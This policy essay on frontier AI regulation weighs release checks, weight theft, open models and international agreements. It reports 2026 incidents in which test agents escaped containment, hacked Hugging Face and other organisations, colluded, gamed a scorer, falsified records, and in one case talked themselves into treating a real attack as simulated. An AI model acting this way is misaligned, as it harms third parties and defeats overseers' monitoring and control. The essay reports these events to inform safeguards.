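Supporters of a release-blocking power often point to the FDA, whose most famous success depended on one official. In 1960, a new drug could go on sale in the United States unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, while the company pressed her to approve it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In 1962, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold. An AI law that allowed release whenever an agency missed its deadline would also depend on individual officials to object in time.

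The FDA's later history suggests that deadlines can affect the quality of decisions even when approval is compulsory. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. The companies can't pick their reviewers, so this is a form of pooled funding. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI agency with a 30-day limit should watch for approvals that cluster on day 29, and should be able to extend a review when a test is unfinished.

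Aircraft regulation shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work because it could never hire enough engineers to do it all. That system helped make flying very safe, but it failed with Boeing's 737 MAX planes, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. An AI agency will also have to use developers' test results, but it should repeat the most important tests itself and record any decision to overrule its testers.

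Companies can also capture a regulator in less obvious ways, such as hiring its staff or helping to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that give them a protective "moat". These risks are reasons to limit what former officials can do for developers soon after leaving, and to include small developers when writing the rules.

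Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that lawmakers can simply copy the FDA. They think approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a licence, fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. A developer can keep changing a model, whereas a drug is a fixed substance. Regulators can estimate a drug's side effects from trials, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of AI's possible harms. Those harms may also spread far beyond the user, and responsibility may be split among the model's developer, the cloud company that runs it and the firms that build on it.

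These problems make a licence less reliable, but most of them would also affect any other way of regulating AI. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could help overcome some of them. A government that follows this advice would build up its testing centre before giving anyone broad power to refuse a release. The United States has so far done nearly the opposite, blocking models while its testing centre has a budget of $10 million and no permanent director.

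## Dangers that a release check cannot catch

A release check examines a model when its developer is ready to offer it to the public. By then the model may have been running inside the company for months. It can do damage while the developer is still training or testing it, and a developer that only uses a model internally may never reach the check at all. The check also cannot stop a thief from copying the model's weights, or someone else from releasing an equivalent model abroad or as open weights.

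### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and the test environment, which was meant to keep them off the internet, failed to do so. Agents (models running with tools and a goal) broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

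METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face without being told to. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat, and METR thinks they joined the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

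A release check would not have prevented this. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. The White House had been approving GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, and the model went on public sale on 9 July, the day after agents in these tests reached the internet. Officials had been vetting the less capable of the two models, and no federal rule required OpenAI to show them the prototype.

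| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in OpenAI's latest hacking tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
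| 23 | A White House official says the president's science adviser has had a briefing |

The government first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said in its 16 July disclosure that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had received a report. The earliest public sign that the White House knew of OpenAI's role is Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), published on 23 July.

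There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report describes agents in training runs leaving messages for one another in May, and some had reached the internet by the 26th. One internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI shut down a compromised system on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

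Senator Josh Hawley accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the messages meant. METR's investigation can't settle the dispute because it focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings.

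Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had never defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, and that existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU, however, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's pauses

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. This happened because a contractor's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the contractor and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public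 on 30 July, so the government knew by 30 July at the latest.

The first breach happened in April. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The letter also quotes Anthropic's account, in which Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

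Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a developer that repeated the exercise would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one more breach. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

OpenAI went further and, on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which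 OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within about five days, much faster than it had disclosed the problems of May and June. But it decided for itself what to pause and when it would be safe to resume.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August, Anthropic revealed that it had a model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Constantin reported that the company has no plans to release it. A law that applied only at release would not cover it.

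Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the developer's staff could misuse such a model, or that it could speed up AI research until people could no longer monitor the work. It might also manipulate its overseers or copy itself to outside computers, even before training ended. Nobody has shown that current models would do all this, but some of it no longer looks far-fetched. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

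A strict release check could make this problem worse. If Alder expected a six-month hold on its next model, it might not apply for release and instead use the model to build a better one. The public would be safe from strangers misusing the model, but the model would do riskier work with less outside scrutiny.

### Stolen weights

Blocking a model's public release does not stop a thief who has already copied its weights from using it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in a little over two hours. If the machines storing the weights could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, or less if the thief compressed the weights.

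Thieves can also copy some of a model's ability without taking its weights. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The White House said the resulting models don't match the originals' full capabilities. That sounds more like distillation than theft of the weights, which would give the thief the original model.

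Deleting a dangerous model is not a complete solution, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Barnett says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind the July attack and restricted researchers' access to it, but outsiders cannot verify this.

Anthropic's June framework would require developers to protect the whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, to hire people to try to break in, and to tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. Evaluators with special access to a model would need matching security, which matters because every release check gives more people access to a dangerous model. The main drawback is slower work, since researchers lose easy access to the models they study. Taxpayers may also have to pay,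 because companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help, according to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse.

### What earlier checks would cost

| Measure | Would it have prevented the July attack? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a large training run | No, because a notice describes the run and not the model's behaviour | Paperwork, and some risk of leaking business plans |
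| Checks at set points in training | Possibly, since agents were already misbehaving in May | Idle chips and more hazardous tests |
| Rules for internal use and testing | Probably, if they required live monitoring | Slower research and more security staff |
| Security standards for weights | Perhaps indirectly, by making internal systems harder to break into | Less convenient access for researchers |
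| Control of hosting and chips | No, because OpenAI was using its own authorised computers | Surveillance of customers and lost sales |

Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government-run project, wants developers to present a safety case before each new stage of development. Suppose that Alder trains on 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Every idle day costs $2.4 million, so four checks that each paused training for three days would cost about $29 million. Alder could reduce that by giving the chips other work during the checks. It could also test a saved copy while training continued, but the unfinished model might then become dangerous before the results arrived.

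More checks also mean more chances for an accident. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, grew out of a safety test. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses for public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Testers who have turned off a model's refusals can still watch what it does and stop it. A rule requiring live monitoring during tests therefore looks like the most worthwhile of these measures. It wouldn't be foolproof, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

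Better containment is expensive, but the largest companies can afford it. After the attack, OpenAI accepted slower research in return for tighter controls. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. At $400,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, six times the budget of the American government's testing centre.

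The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before training begins. Such rules would address risks from theft and internal use as well as release. However, officials would have to judge models before they were built, using forecasts that have often missed new abilities. The approach makes more sense for a few clearly described systems than as a general licensing requirement for training.

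### Whether governments are losing the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments that later decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need as many as 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can find and monitor huge clusters, so they can prevent a dangerous model from being trained. Once its weights have spread, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

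Several trends could remove even the first option. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed. AI companies are gaining political influence, and the public is coming to depend on their products. Barnett lists 15 such developments and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the mere development of a catastrophically dangerous model. He wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

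How long governments can detect the training of dangerous models depends heavily on how fast the computing requirement falls. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and that governments can't find clusters of ten chips. The requirement would have to fall 10,000-fold before someone could train the model unseen in the same time. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so this would take between a little over two years and about eight. Governments will probably lose the ability to detect such training, but the estimates vary too widely to show whether that will happen during this presidency or the one after next.

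A government could also lose the power to stop everyone while keeping the power to restrain the few companies with the best models. Barnett is mainly concerned with restraining everyone, and he accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to tolerate more risk. A three-month hold on Alder 4 doesn't depend much on whether someone could train an older model on hidden chips.

Barnett's case for acting before there is a clear signal needs a limit, because it could justify almost any precaution at any time. It is persuasive for modest measures that keep options open, such as recording where large stocks of chips are, building location checks into new chips, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. It is much less persuasive for restrictions on research, which he thinks governments would need to restrain progress for more than a few months.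 Enforcing those restrictions might involve regularly interviewing scientists about their work, which few democracies would accept without stronger evidence of danger than they have now.

### Open-weight models

A domestic ban can stop a company from publishing a model's weights. It can also cover websites that host them, cloud companies that run them and businesses that build them into products. But it can't remove copies from private computers or foreign servers. If 5,000 people had downloaded a model and 99 percent obeyed an order to delete it, 50 copies would remain, and any of their owners could publish the model again.

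Training away the safeguards in published weights can cost as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A government therefore has to act before publication, or while only a small group has the weights. Barnett notes that even with a small group, the government would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

American policy on open models was unsettled in the summer of 2026. Press reports said the voluntary framework would exempt them, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering including them. A White House official quoted by Semafor did not rule out separate action over Chinese models, while the national cyber director said the country needed to strengthen its open-source industry.

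The July attack gives opponents of a ban a good example. Hugging Face ended it with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A ban on such models would have deprived Hugging Face of that help without stopping the attackers, which were American closed models. One case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than criminals overall, but it does show that a ban can weaken security.

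### Foreign models and international agreement

If a foreign company offers a dangerous model through its own servers, the American government can block its sales in the United States and penalise firms that do business with it. But criminals in other countries can still use the model to attack American hospitals, whose security staff would lose legal access to it. A domestic ban makes most sense when the danger comes from American customers or when the foreign company cares enough about the American market to change its model.

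Foreign competition also limits how long a country can hold back its own developers, since open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. An international agreement could allow longer restraint. Under the plan Barnett describes, countries would ban training above a set amount of computation, move large stocks of chips into monitored data centres and let rivals verify that they had complied. The United States and China would have to agree first, because they lead the field and could bring in their allies.

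Such inspections have a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a file. They could check chips, power supplies and data centres, but an agreement couldn't recall weights that were already public, so it would be most useful before a dangerous model existed. Military data centres would be another obstacle, because neither side would want the other's inspectors inside them.

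Smaller agreements would be easier to reach. Governments could tell each other about serious incidents, or share the locations of their largest data centres. That would give each side some evidence about whether the other was close to building a dangerous model, though it wouldn't stop a release.

### Spending on resilience instead

Because models can avoid a release check in many ways, some critics would rather spend money on withstanding attacks. Castro, who opposes licensing, wants governments to repair insecure software, and Toner thinks preparing for dangerous abilities is more realistic than stopping their spread. Such preparation helps whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign one or no AI at all. Hugging Face's own staff and tools stopped the July attack on its systems before OpenAI noticed it.

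Anthropic's framework lists many possible investments. For biological threats, these include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers. For hacking, they include sending engineers to help water utilities and small hospitals, keeping spare control equipment for the power grid, and processing 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today, in under seven days. Many of these would be worth having anyway, since respirators, for example, also protect people in a natural pandemic.

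Testing and resilience compete less for money than the argument suggests. The proposed $77 million increase for the federal cybersecurity agency is more than seven times the testing centre's budget, so doubling that budget would take only a small part of the increase. The main cost of a hold falls on the developer and its customers. It would therefore make little sense to underfund the testing centre to pay for resilience.

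The stronger reply is that defences take time to build. Anthropic, which recommends both approaches, warns that the most important ones take years and that nobody can assemble them in a crisis. Suppose that hospitals need four years to replace their vulnerable systems at a steady pace. If they start when a dangerous model appears and criminals get an equivalent seven months later, the hospitals will have replaced about 15 percent of them by then. Delaying the criminals by another three months would add only 6 percentage points, whereas starting two years earlier would add 50. This example supports spending on resilience now, but most hospitals would still be exposed if the dangerous model arrived next year.
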